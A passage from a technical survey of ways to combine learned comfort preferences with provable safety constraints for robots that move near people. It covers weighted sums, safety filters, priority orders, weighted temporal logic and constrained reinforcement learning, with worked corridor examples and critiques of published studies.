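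Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) report in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* that margins for different sources of error can work well separately but make a robot extremely cautious when combined. In practice, engineers often give up part of the theoretical guarantee and tune the margins until the robot performs acceptably.

Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only the condition that the engineers wrote down, not how the person feels, although the law may separately require designers to limit psychological stress. In the corridor, the condition h = d − 0.5 forbids the fast pass because its gap is only 0.4 metres. But if the robot keeps the full 1.1 metres, and robot and person are treated as points, the condition with α = 1 lets it drive past at about 1.4 metres per second. Once the two are level, the gap is no longer shrinking and the condition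 sets no speed limit. It therefore permits passes at both 0.5 and 1.4 metres per second, even if the person by the wall finds the slower one comfortable and the faster one frightening.

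## How can a learned comfort objective be combined with a hard constraint?

The delivery robot can pass the person by the wall in many ways while keeping a minimum distance, and a learned comfort model can rank them. Engineers can combine the distance constraint and the comfort model in several ways, which differ mainly in what the robot does when the model is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot chooses only the gap y, in metres, that it leaves when it passes. A wider gap means a longer detour, which costs y. A gap of less than a metre also makes the person uneasy, which costs w(1 − y)², where w is a weight that a program has learned from people's ratings. From a metre upwards there is no discomfort. The robot therefore minimises

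J(y) = y + w(1 − y)² if y is below 1, and J(y) = y otherwise.

When the gap y is below a metre, the slope of J is 1 − 2w(1 − y). If w is more than 0.5, the slope is zero at the best gap, y = 1 − 1/(2w). This gap is 0.33 metres with w = 0.75 and 0.75 metres with w = 2.

Now the engineers add a hard minimum of 0.5 metres. With w = 0.75, the robot must move out to 0.5 metres, where the slope of J is 0.25. This slope is the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the total cost would fall if the engineers relaxed the minimum. Lowering the minimum by a centimetre would reduce the cost by about 0.0025. With w = 2, the robot already leaves 0.75 metres, so the constraint is inactive and its multiplier is zero.

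If the minimum is 1.2 metres instead, the robot leaves 1.2 metres for every w, because the discomfort term is zero at all the permitted gaps. A nervous person and an indifferent one get the same pass, and more ratings would not change it. (In the corridor, where the widest gap is 1.1 metres, the robot could not pass at all.)

Even the 0.5-metre minimum removes some of the comfort model's influence. The best gap exceeds 0.5 metres only if w is more than 1, so the robot keeps the same gap for someone with a weight of 0.2 as for someone with a weight of 0.9. For a minimum of m metres, with m below 1, comfort affects the gap only if w is more than 1 / (2(1 − m)), which is 2.5 for a minimum of 0.8 metres. Engineers can do this kind of calculation before they collect any preferences, to check whether the constraint leaves the robot any choice.

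### Five designs and a wrong comfort model

The table compares five ways to implement the 0.5-metre minimum. It gives the resulting gap for the correct comfort model, with w = 0.75, and for a model that has wrongly learned that discomfort increases with distance. The wrong model adds a penalty of 3 per metre, so the robot minimises y + 3y, or 4y. Such a model could come from mistaking a correlation for a preference, as Diehl and colleagues warned.

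| Design | Treatment of the minimum | Gap, correct model | Gap, reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each metre short of the minimum costs 2 | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Constrained optimisation | The planner considers only gaps of at least 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Comfort planner and safety filter | The planner ignores the minimum, and a filter corrects its choice | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Priority order | The planner minimises the shortfall first and the other costs second | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
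| Constrained reinforcement learning | A penalty during training, here also 2 per metre, discourages shortfalls | 0.5 m | 0 m |

All five designs give the same gap with the correct model, so tests with that model would not distinguish them. With the reversed model, the weighted sum and this version of constrained reinforcement learning bring the robot into contact with the person. Constrained optimisation, the filter and the priority order keep the minimum gap whatever the comfort model predicts, but only if a permitted option exists, the assumptions behind the guarantee hold, and the comfort model cannot alter the constraint itself.

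### Weighted sums

The penalty of 2 works with the correct model because any penalty above the multiplier, 0.25 per metre, would hold the robot at exactly 0.5 metres. With the reversed model, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Engineers could set it to 100, but a neural network can learn a reward that changes very steeply with distance, so they can't be sure in advance that any fixed penalty is large enough.

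Penalizing the squared shortfall always leaves the robot slightly too close, because the penalty fades to nothing near the limit. With the correct comfort model, the gap is 0.488 metres when the penalty is 10 times the squared shortfall, and 0.499 metres when it is 100 times.

Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, used a weighted sum to make learning from demonstrations safer. They trained a program to imitate a demonstrator and added a second loss whenever its actions broke the condition of a control barrier function:

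total loss = imitation loss + w × barrier loss.

They tested it in simulation with a race car and a drone that had to reach a target among moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of collisions per run and how often the program reached its target.

| Task | Collisions, imitation only | Collisions, with barrier loss | Target reached, imitation only | Target reached, with barrier loss |
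|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 8 obstacles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 97% | 95% |
| Car, 16 obstacles | 1.00 | 0.80 | 63% | 64% |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 | 0.31 | 34% | 30% |

The barrier loss reduced collisions with little harm to task performance, but many collisions remained. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the trade-off between safety and reaching the target. A higher w would shift this trade-off but not remove it. The barrier function was itself a neural network, trained on demonstrations and 1,024 computer-generated states close to obstacles, so even a program that satisfied its condition everywhere would not be proven safe.

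### Optimising comfort inside a constraint

In constrained optimisation, the planner searches only among trajectories that satisfy the safety condition. Robots often do this with model predictive control, in which the planner plans the next few moments, the robot carries out the beginning of the plan, and the planner then replans from the new situation.

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, used this method for a factory arm that picks up and places objects next to a person. For each moment of the planned motion, the program looks for a flat plane that separates the person's predicted hand position from the arm. The arm must stay at least a set safety distance from that plane, and every planned motion must end with the arm at rest. These conditions and the limits on joint speed and acceleration are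 hard constraints, while following the intended task motion is a soft objective.

If the hand moves as predicted, the arm will not hit it, and the arm always has a plan that brings it to a stop. But the predictions come from a neural network that extrapolates from recent hand positions recorded by a camera, and the fixed safety distance absorbs only small errors. The constraints also rely on a linear approximation of how the arm moves, and they cover the hand but not other body parts, such as the head of someone who leans in. Lopez and colleagues rely on the arm's mechanical design to limit injuries if contact occurs.

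The researchers chose two speed settings and two distance settings by hand, which gave four behaviours, rather than learning comfort from data. The distance setting scales the safety distance in the constraint, so a learned comfort model that replaced these settings would be able to change the safety margin. If the model wrongly predicted that a person liked the robot to be close, it could weaken the constraint, unless the engineers set a lower limit that the model could not change.

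In the study, 111 people with an average age of 25 experienced all four behaviours. After each one, they rated their workload and described the arm on ten scales, such as confident to hesitant. Neither speed nor distance significantly affected workload. People rated the arm as more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down to avoid them than when it sped up. On the four-point scale from confident to hesitant, the averages were about 2.5 for slowing down and 2.2 for speeding up. Distance had no significant effect on any of the ten scales.

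Lopez and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than clearance for social acceptability. That may hold for the impression a robot makes, but an arm can seem confident and still make people uneasy. In an experiment by Song and colleagues with a delivery robot, people felt less safe with every increase in speed. Lopez and colleagues leave perceived safety for future work. One of their ten scales ran from aggressive to gentle, which is closer to comfort, but they report no result for it. Their finding that distance had no effect also depends on how far apart the two distance settings were.

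### A comfort planner followed by a filter

The proof covers only the filter, so engineers can replace the comfort model without redoing the proof. In the worked example, the filter gives the same answer as constrained optimisation because the robot chooses only one quantity and its objective gets steadily worse as the gap grows or shrinks from the best value.

The two designs can behave differently when the robot has a choice of route. Suppose a person is standing in a corridor, and the robot can pass 0.4 metres from them on the left or 0.9 metres on the right. A planner that does not include the 0.5-metre minimum may choose the left because the route is shorter. The filter then stops the robot in front of the person, because it does not search for another route. A planner that includes the minimum would choose the right from the start.

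The filter can also spoil a plan that was comfortable as a whole. If the planner set a very slow speed because the path passed close to a person, the filter will widen the gap and may leave the robot moving slowly for no reason. If the filter brakes abruptly, the jerk may be more unpleasant than anything in the original plan, since the comfort model never scored the corrected motion.

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, put a preference planner on top of a provably safe controller for a robot arm. A user might say, "Hand me the screwdriver, and make sure the handle is pointing towards me". A language model then writes a list of steps, short programs that estimate how likely the user is to approve of each movement, and settings for the controller. The planner looks for the movements with the highest product

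P(the plan works) × P(the user approves).

Earlier systems added such terms instead of multiplying them. With invented numbers for three ways to pick up the screwdriver, the difference looks like this:

| Grasp | Plan works | User approves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the handle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| By the very tip | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| By the rod | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

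The sum is highest for the tip, where the arm will probably drop the screwdriver. The product is highest for the rod, which has a reasonable chance of both working and pleasing the user. But the product is still a soft objective, because it rules out a plan only if a factor is exactly zero. A plan with a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.3 chance of approval would score 0.27, more than the rod.

The underlying controller enforces physical safety, so safety does not depend on this product. The controller has one mode that guarantees a complete stop before any contact, one that allows contact at low speed, and one that limits the contact force. The researchers defined its settings in advance, from a "beginner" setting, with joint speeds up to 0.25 radians per second and contact at up to 0.05 metres per second, to an "expert" setting, with limits of 2.0 radians per second and 0.2 metres per second.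 A badly written approval program therefore can't make the arm exceed the limits of the chosen setting. However, the language model chooses the mode, and the mode determines which guarantee applies. If the model selects the contact mode for someone who does not want the arm to touch them, the arm may touch them without violating the proven guarantee.

The planner also assumes that a plan is about equally likely to work under all controller settings, since these mainly change the speed. This assumption is convenient, but it ignores interruptions by the safety controller. If someone keeps reaching across the arm's path, the arm may stop repeatedly during a plan that the planner rated almost certain to work.

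Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, took part in a handover test with a real arm. They first tried the three controller settings, and half chose the expert setting, half the intermediate one, and nobody the slowest and gentlest. They then received the screwdriver from a version that planned only for success, from one that also followed the instruction about the handle, and from one that followed their own instructions. They felt more comfortable with both preference-based versions than with the success-only one (p ≤ 0.025), and 94% preferred the version with the handle instruction. The main difference was which end of the screwdriver they received. The results therefore show that people liked having their instructions followed, but they don't show how the safety controller's interventions felt.

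In simulation, Thumm and colleagues compared the product with a sum on 15 tasks in which the arm rearranged objects. The product succeeded about as often as the sum or more often, and it scored significantly higher on preferences, but the preference scores came from functions the researchers had written, not from people. The language model, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, took 29 seconds on average to answer a request, which is acceptable for a handover but much too slow for a robot that meets someone in a corridor.

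### Priority orders

With a strict priority order, the robot compares its options on the most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries compare words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) develops such an order for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If avoiding collisions ranks above not crossing a double line, a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle in its lane will cross the line. Engineers can leave the order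 of two rules open. If every rule has its own rank, the order is lexicographic.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses rulebooks in which collision avoidance can outrank passenger comfort, defined as low jerk and low acceleration. Every rule in a higher-ranked group takes precedence over every rule in a lower-ranked one, so under that ranking no improvement in comfort can justify a collision.

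Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn lower-ranked details from data, such as how much room local drivers leave around obstacles. If the safety rules rank highest, they write, the car could adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". However, the ranking protects only what the top rule measures. If that rule counts only predicted collisions, a passing distance of 5 centimetres satisfies it, and bad data could teach the car to pass that close to a pedestrian, who would be in danger if they moved unexpectedly. To avoid this, engineers have to include the full safety margin in the top rule.

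They also have to set a point at which that rule is satisfied. In the worked example, the top rule measures the shortfall below 0.5 metres. The shortfall is zero for every larger gap, so all those gaps tie and the comfort model can break the tie. If the top rule were simply "leave as much room as possible", hardly any options would tie, and the robot in the corridor would leave 1.1 metres for every value of w. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical paper on lexicographic objectives, describes how even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second. A robot that ranked the probability of a collision first would accept any amount of discomfort to reduce that probability from 0.0010% to 0.0009%, even though its estimate is probably not that precise.

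Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training methods that maximise one reward first and then a second without giving up any of the first. They used these methods to impose safety constraints, and proved that the methods converge to policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) that are optimal in this sense. Convergence is a weaker guarantee than a safety filter provides, because it covers where training eventually leads but not what the robot does during training or after a run that stopped early. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for such tasks as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal.

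### Weighted signal temporal logic

A learned score can also have a priority built into its mathematics. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) does this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One such condition is "the car always stays below 30 kilometres per hour while someone is crossing".

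A trajectory's margin for a condition is positive if the trajectory satisfies the condition and negative if it does not. For two conditions joined by "and", the overall value is the smaller margin, and for "or" it is the larger one. For "always", the value is the smallest margin over time, and for "eventually" it is the largest. The weighted version multiplies the margins by positive weights, which a program learns from people's comparisons.

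Suppose the delivery robot must leave at least 0.5 metres and drive at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Its score for a pass is then

min(w₁ × (gap − 0.5), w₂ × (1.5 − speed)).

| Pass | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 | Score, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, A gets the highest score. If a person prefers the slower pass B, the program can fit this preference by tripling the weight on the gap. The score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, so a higher weight on the gap makes the gap less likely to determine the score, which lets B outscore A even though B has the smaller gap. Pass C breaks the distance rule, so its distance margin is negative and stays negative under any positive weight. No choice of positive weights can therefore rank C above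 A or B, even if the person prefers it.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people in each of two simulated driving scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario, participants compared 50 pairs of trajectories that all obeyed the traffic rules. The learned scores matched people's choices on 77.0% of the pairs kept out of training at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A Bradley–Terry model reached 75.7% and 88.4%, and a support vector machine 76.7% and 88.7%. The safety property therefore did not reduce accuracy in these tests.

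The researchers then tested one participant's stop-sign models on pairs of one lawful and one unlawful trajectory. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the lawful trajectory higher in only 40% of cases and the support vector machine in 31%, both below chance. Both models used the unweighted rule margin as a feature, but the training data contained no violations, so they had not learned how to treat negative values. After the researchers added 50 mixed pairs to the training data, the figures rose to 87% and 100%. The weighted logic scored 100% both times, as the proof guarantees.

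The proof covers only the ranking. A car also needs a controller that turns the highest-ranked trajectory into motion and copes with other road users, and the 2023 study left that controller to future work. People chose between trajectories but never rated a car that drove according to their own weights. They judged driving style, not how safe they would feel on the crossing.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) improves the learning step. The earlier program mostly tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. The newer one takes logarithms, which turn products of weights into sums, so a standard solver can find the weights that satisfy the most comparisons. The paper also extends the method to rankings and demonstrations and applies it to robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

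The guarantee restricts which preferences the score can represent. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) considers four trajectories that all satisfy two conditions joined by "and", with margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Of the 24 possible rankings, the paper lists seven that some choice of weights can produce, but two of these cannot occur and the list omits one that can, so the correct number is six. No choice of weights can represent someone who prefers both extreme trajectories to both moderate ones.

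Engineers can fix this by writing the same rule twice, joined by "or". The new formula permits exactly the same trajectories but can produce all 24 rankings, because each copy has its own weights. Joining the copies with "and" does not help. Engineers can therefore make the comfort model more flexible without weakening the rule, but they have to consider preferences when choosing how to write the rule.

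### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize reward while keeping the average of a second quantity within a limit. If that quantity is 1 for each encounter in which the robot comes too close and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 permits an average of one close pass in a hundred encounters. A limit of zero permits none, but the program estimates the average only from its training runs, so it may still exceed the limit.

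Many methods adjust the multiplier during training. In the worked example with w = 0.75, the program starts with a multiplier of zero and raises it after each round by the remaining shortfall in the gap. The gap grows from 0.33 to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.49 metres as the multiplier approaches 0.25. The robot comes too close in each of these rounds, which is harmless in simulation but not in a hospital corridor. An error in the comfort model changes the required multiplier, so if the program stops adjusting too early, the robot may also come too close after training.

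*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a walking humanoid in this way. For safety, the program checks whether each action would break a barrier condition on the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it would, the program still carries out the action but records a cost, whereas a filter would replace the action. The training method penalises costs above a limit with a fixed weight. The cost limit for coming closer than 0.8 metres is zero.

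The paper represents comfort as a set of rewards with hand-chosen weights. The robot gets the most reward for staying 1.2 metres from people, and other terms are meant to discourage it from moving or accelerating straight towards obstacles and encourage it to curve around them. The formulas for approach speed and acceleration are already negative, and the paper gives each a weight of −1, so as printed they would reward the robot for rushing at people. This is presumably a misprint, but if the code had the same error, only the penalty would counteract that reward.

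The researchers compared three programs, with ten runs each past stationary obstacles.

| Program | Time within 0.6 m (s) | Time between 0.6 and 1.2 m (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards and penalties | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Constrained training | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Constrained training with barrier costs and comfort rewards | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The full method did best but still spent 0.8 seconds in the zone the researchers call unsafe. They define a safe policy as one that stays out of that zone with probability 1, so this policy doesn't meet their definition. The test was also more lenient than the training, because the threshold for an unsafe distance was 0.6 metres instead of 0.8. Among moving humanoids in simulation, the full method succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 70% for constrained training alone and 56% for ordinary rewards.

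The paper doesn't show how much the comfort rewards contributed, because it describes the simpler constrained program inconsistently. In one place the program is the full method without comfort rewards, and in another its cost depends only on distance and it has no barrier condition. The paper measures comfort as the time the robot spent between 0.6 and 1.2 metres from stationary obstacles rather than people, and nobody rated how comfortable the robot's motion felt. A real humanoid did avoid a person who suddenly approached it from behind, but the paper does not report what that person thought of it.

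## What happens when comfort and the constraint conflict?

A filter proven to keep the minimum distance can still make a delivery robot crawl, jerk or stop in front of the person by the wall, and its designers then have a reason to loosen the safety constraint. However, the five designs for combining comfort with a minimum distance all assume that engineers won't change the constraint once they have set it.

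### When preferences loosen the filter

Cosner and colleagues let a person's preferences set the filter itself. Their four-legged robot had to walk between stationary obstacles that it located by camera. Its filter enforced an extended barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h + φ·g² + a + b·|v|.

Here |v| is the size of the command, which combines forward speed and turning rate, and g is how strongly commands affect h. The parameter α sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. A larger φ protects against errors in how the legs carry out commands, while a and b protect against errors in the measured obstacle positions.

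The robot tried three settings per round. A user compared their performance and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe". From these answers, a program estimated how much the user would like other settings and chose the next three, avoiding those it predicted the user would call unsafe. There were 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 trials. There were 13,310 possible settings.

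The last column of the table follows from the condition. When the robot heads straight for an obstacle, g is 1, and the robot must stop once h falls to (φ + a) / α.

| Setting | α | φ | a | b | h where the robot stops (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the proof | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 | 0.28 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Preferred after the laboratory rounds | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
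| Preferred after the outdoor rounds | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In simulation, the setting derived from the proof was safe, but the robot made no progress towards its goal with that setting. With the preferred setting, the robot walked between the obstacles, and Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations during the search.

The paper may have swapped a and b in the first row. As printed, the cautious setting would let the robot get closer to an obstacle than the preferred setting does. The proof also requires a to be at least α times the largest measurement error, which comes to 0.2 for the simulated error of 0.1 metres. If the two values were swapped back, the robot would stop at 0.49 metres, which better fits its failure to progress.

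In either order, the preferred settings do not meet the theorem's condition, which sets a minimum for both a and b. The minimum for b is proportional to the measurement error. A b of 0.015 is 3% of the printed value, so it covers only 3% of the error the researchers assumed, or 23% if they swapped the numbers, and a b of zero covers none. The search stopped at 0.05, so the program could not have chosen the proof's value even if the user had wanted it.

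Cosner and colleagues point out that any positive values of the four parameters still give some protection against disturbances and measurement errors. This argument does not strictly cover the laboratory parameters, because b is zero there. If the measured positions are exact and the legs' error is at most δ, h stays above −δ² / (4φα). For an error of 0.2 metres per second, the robot could go 1 centimetre past the edge of the safe set with the parameters from the proof and 2 centimetres with the outdoor ones.

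The argument for the trade is that the proof relies on worst-case estimates, which often make a robot too cautious and may prevent it from reaching its goal. On this view, an "unsafe" setting is undesirable but not catastrophic, because the filter still provides some protection. Learning methods that must never try an unsafe setting would have ruled out many good settings.

This is reasonable for a slow robot among boxes, but less so for one among people. If a setting failed once in 50 passes, there would still be an 83% chance that all nine outdoor trials went well. The safety labels are also weak evidence. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox from several of the same researchers, treats such labels as noisier than comparisons because earlier work found numerical scores less reliable. The user judged performance and safety by watching, and nobody stood among the obstacles,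 so the experiment did not measure a bystander's comfort.

Engineers can avoid this erosion by letting preferences set only what the safety proof does not fix. In the filter by Wabersich and colleagues, one parameter determines how aggressively the filter intervenes, and the safety guarantee holds for every permitted value as long as disturbances stay within a known bound. The walking robot was limited by its margins for measurement error, so adjusting such a parameter alone would not have helped it. Better cameras would have helped, because halving the measurement error halves the minimum for both a and b.

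Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, apply preferences to a filter that only advises. An operator flies a drone with a joystick that pushes back when the filter disagrees with the command. Afterwards the operator watches a recording and changes the force at a few moments, for example to get an earlier and stronger push near pedestrians. A program then adjusts two gains, k₁ and k₂, in the condition

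d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁·h − k₂·dh/dt

until the filter produces forces close to those the operator wanted. The drone always carries out the operator's own command, so preferences cannot weaken a guarantee about its motion, because there isn't one.

If engineers let this filter control the drone directly, they would have to restrict the gains. Suppose the drone starts at rest with h at 1 metre and always accelerates towards the obstacle as hard as the condition allows. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 it never crosses the edge of the safe set, but with both gains at 1 it crosses it by 16 centimetres. An operator who prefers a gentler push could therefore choose gains that no longer prevent a collision. Zhang and Tron leave a user study to future work.

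### Abrupt corrections

Even a filter with the right settings can make a comfortable plan unpleasant. Suppose a program commands the robot to drive straight at a standing person at 1 metre per second, and the filter preserves a gap of at least 0.5 metres with α = 1. The filter does nothing until the gap is 1.5 metres, and then the robot immediately brakes at 1 metre per second squared. With α = 2, it would start braking at 1 metre and brake twice as hard.

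Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, replace this switch with a gradual correction. For a robot driving straight at someone, their formula becomes

speed = v + s(h/δ) · s(σ/μ) · σ, with σ = α·h − v.

Here v is the proposed speed and σ is how far v is below the ordinary filter's limit. The function s(z) = 1 − 3z² + 2z³ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1, and stays constant outside that range. The constants δ and μ determine how early the correction begins. The table uses δ = 2 metres and μ = 0.5 metres per second.

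| Gap (m) | Ordinary filter (m/s) | Smooth filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The robot no longer starts braking suddenly, and it still never gets closer than 0.5 metres, because the correction has its full strength at the edge of the safe set. But it speeds up slightly before it slows down, because the formula penalises any difference from the limit, even when the proposed speed is already below it. This doesn't invalidate the proof, though a person watching the robot approach might not like it.

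Smaili and Berkane tested the filter only in simulation, and their aim was accurate control. Smooth commands make extra information available, and a simulated drone that used it could follow the commands with much lower control gains than it needed otherwise. Lower gains are useful because high gains amplify disturbances. It is still unknown whether people find such a filter more comfortable. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which had 83 people drive in a racing simulator, describes itself as the first systematic study of how human operators interact with safety filters. All of its participants were drivers, so it did not examine bystanders.

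### The robot that stops

A filter can also bring a robot to a permanent halt. If a person stands exactly between the robot and its goal, the program keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps removing it, so the robot stays still. With one person, a small sideways offset is usually enough for the robot to slide around them. Two people standing shoulder to shoulder form a flatter barrier, and the sideways part of the command steers the robot back to the point opposite its goal, where it gets stuck again.

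Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these equilibria by tuning the filter together with the controller that proposes the commands. In simulations, robots no longer got stuck at certain points and still never left the safe set. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, a much simpler problem than moving through a crowd.

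In crowds, robots also stop because of uncertainty. If a robot guards against everything that people nearby might do, the space they could occupy soon surrounds it, and no movement appears safe. Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem. In the corridor, the widest possible gap is 1.1 metres. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres from the person, it has 0.6 metres to spare, which the person could cross in less than 0.4 seconds by walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Passing takes several seconds, so a robot that assumes the person could do this would never begin.

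Tighter predictions help because, with the 0.3-metre margin from the conformal prediction example, the robot can usually count on a gap of 0.8 metres one second ahead. But forecast errors change with the crowd, so a margin measured on a quiet morning may be too small at noon. *CoCoNav* (2026) therefore keeps recalibrating the margins as the robot drives, separately for each forecast length. This is meant to let the robot make progress without an unnoticed loss of safety when its forecasts get worse.

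Stopping can also cause problems for people nearby, who may dislike a robot that stops in their way and can't tell whether it is waiting for them or broken, as the *Look Further* pilot study found. Reinhardt and Bengler, in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, study an alternative in which the robot backs off a little at a bottleneck to show that the person may go first. They suggest that how far people expect it to move depends on the robot's size and their own viewpoint. The robot's filter also has to check that there is free space behind the robot for it to back into.

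### When no command satisfies every condition

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second. It must keep at least 0.5 metres from people, and for comfort it should brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. The table shows what happens if someone steps out of a doorway ahead of it and stands still.

| Distance to the person (m) | Braking needed to keep 0.5 m (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|
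| 1.10 | 0.83 | Both conditions hold |
| 0.85 | 1.43 | The robot has to brake uncomfortably hard |
| 0.70 | 2.50 | The brakes manage only 2, so the gap shrinks to 0.45 m |

In the last two cases, a program that treats both conditions as hard finds no solution, so it returns no command just when the robot most needs one. In their experiments, Cosner and colleagues counted such failures as unsafe and limited the robot's speed and turning rate to fixed ranges.

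Engineers usually prevent this with a slack variable, which is the amount by which a command may miss a condition:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² + p·δ², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h − δ and δ ≥ 0.

The penalty p is very large, so the slack δ stays close to zero unless the condition cannot hold. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) suggests a value such as 10¹² and recommends slack only for constraints that have low priority or that the system may violate.

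Some robots don't need slack to find a command. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) considers robots whose speed engineers can set directly. As long as these robots are inside their safe sets, standing still satisfies every constraint, so slack only changes how they move. Standing still is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints when something else moves independently, as pedestrians do. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which studies unmanned boats, finds that the constraints can also become impossible to satisfy together when vehicles start too close to each other or when the model leaves out wind or currents. Its filter adds slack only to the constraints that make the problem unsolvable.

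Slack on a safety constraint weakens the guarantee by an amount engineers can calculate. If the slack never exceeds δ_max, h never falls below −δ_max / α. With α = 1, a maximum slack of 0.1 metres per second and a nominal minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the robot still keeps 0.4 metres. Engineers who need the full 0.5 can set the nominal minimum to 0.6. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that limited braking can force a robot to use slack however high the penalty, as in the last row of the table.

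*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) multiplies the slack by the value of the barrier function. In the simplest case, the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −(α + μ)·h,

where μ is the slack. The robot may then approach the edge of the safe set faster than planned, but at the edge itself h is zero and the slack has no effect. This preserves the guarantee, provided that the robot is physically able to stop at the edge.

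Comfort should yield before physical safety does. The navigation method *SCET-CBF* (2026) has a suitable structure for this because it searches only among commands that satisfy the hard constraints and gives each preference about how to move its own slack. Every safe command remains available, however much it violates the preferences. If the delivery robot treated its braking limit as such a preference, it would exceed the limit by 0.43 metres per second squared when the person is 0.85 metres away, rather than get closer than 0.5 metres to spare them the jolt.

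The right order of priority is less obvious when neither condition is about comfort. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes field-of-view constraints in its safety filter for flying robots. A robot has to see obstacles to avoid them, so relaxing these constraints too much in favor of collision avoidance could itself lead to a collision. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) presents a method for robots in physical contact with people that may relax its limit on kinetic energy to preserve the planned motion in space. Kinetic energy affects how badly a collision hurts, so engineers should check that the planned motion deserves the higher priority.

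Smaili and Berkane propose adding up smooth penalties for several obstacles, since a program can always minimise such a sum. But the command that minimises the sum may not satisfy the condition for every obstacle. If a robot is caught between two people walking towards each other, the program will return a compromise command even though no command keeps the minimum distance from both.

It is better to prevent the conflict. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a command only if a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, will still be possible afterwards. If the delivery robot slowed to 0.6 metres per second before the doorway, it could stop within 0.18 metres at the comfortable braking rate. It could then satisfy both conditions even if someone stepped out 0.7 metres ahead. Slowing down would add a few seconds at every doorway, including the many from which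 nobody steps out.

### When a startled person moves

Giving up comfort to preserve safety can fail if discomfort changes what the person does. A robot may pass someone at a distance and speed that would be safe if they stood still, but if startled, they may jump back, throw out an arm or step into the robot's path.

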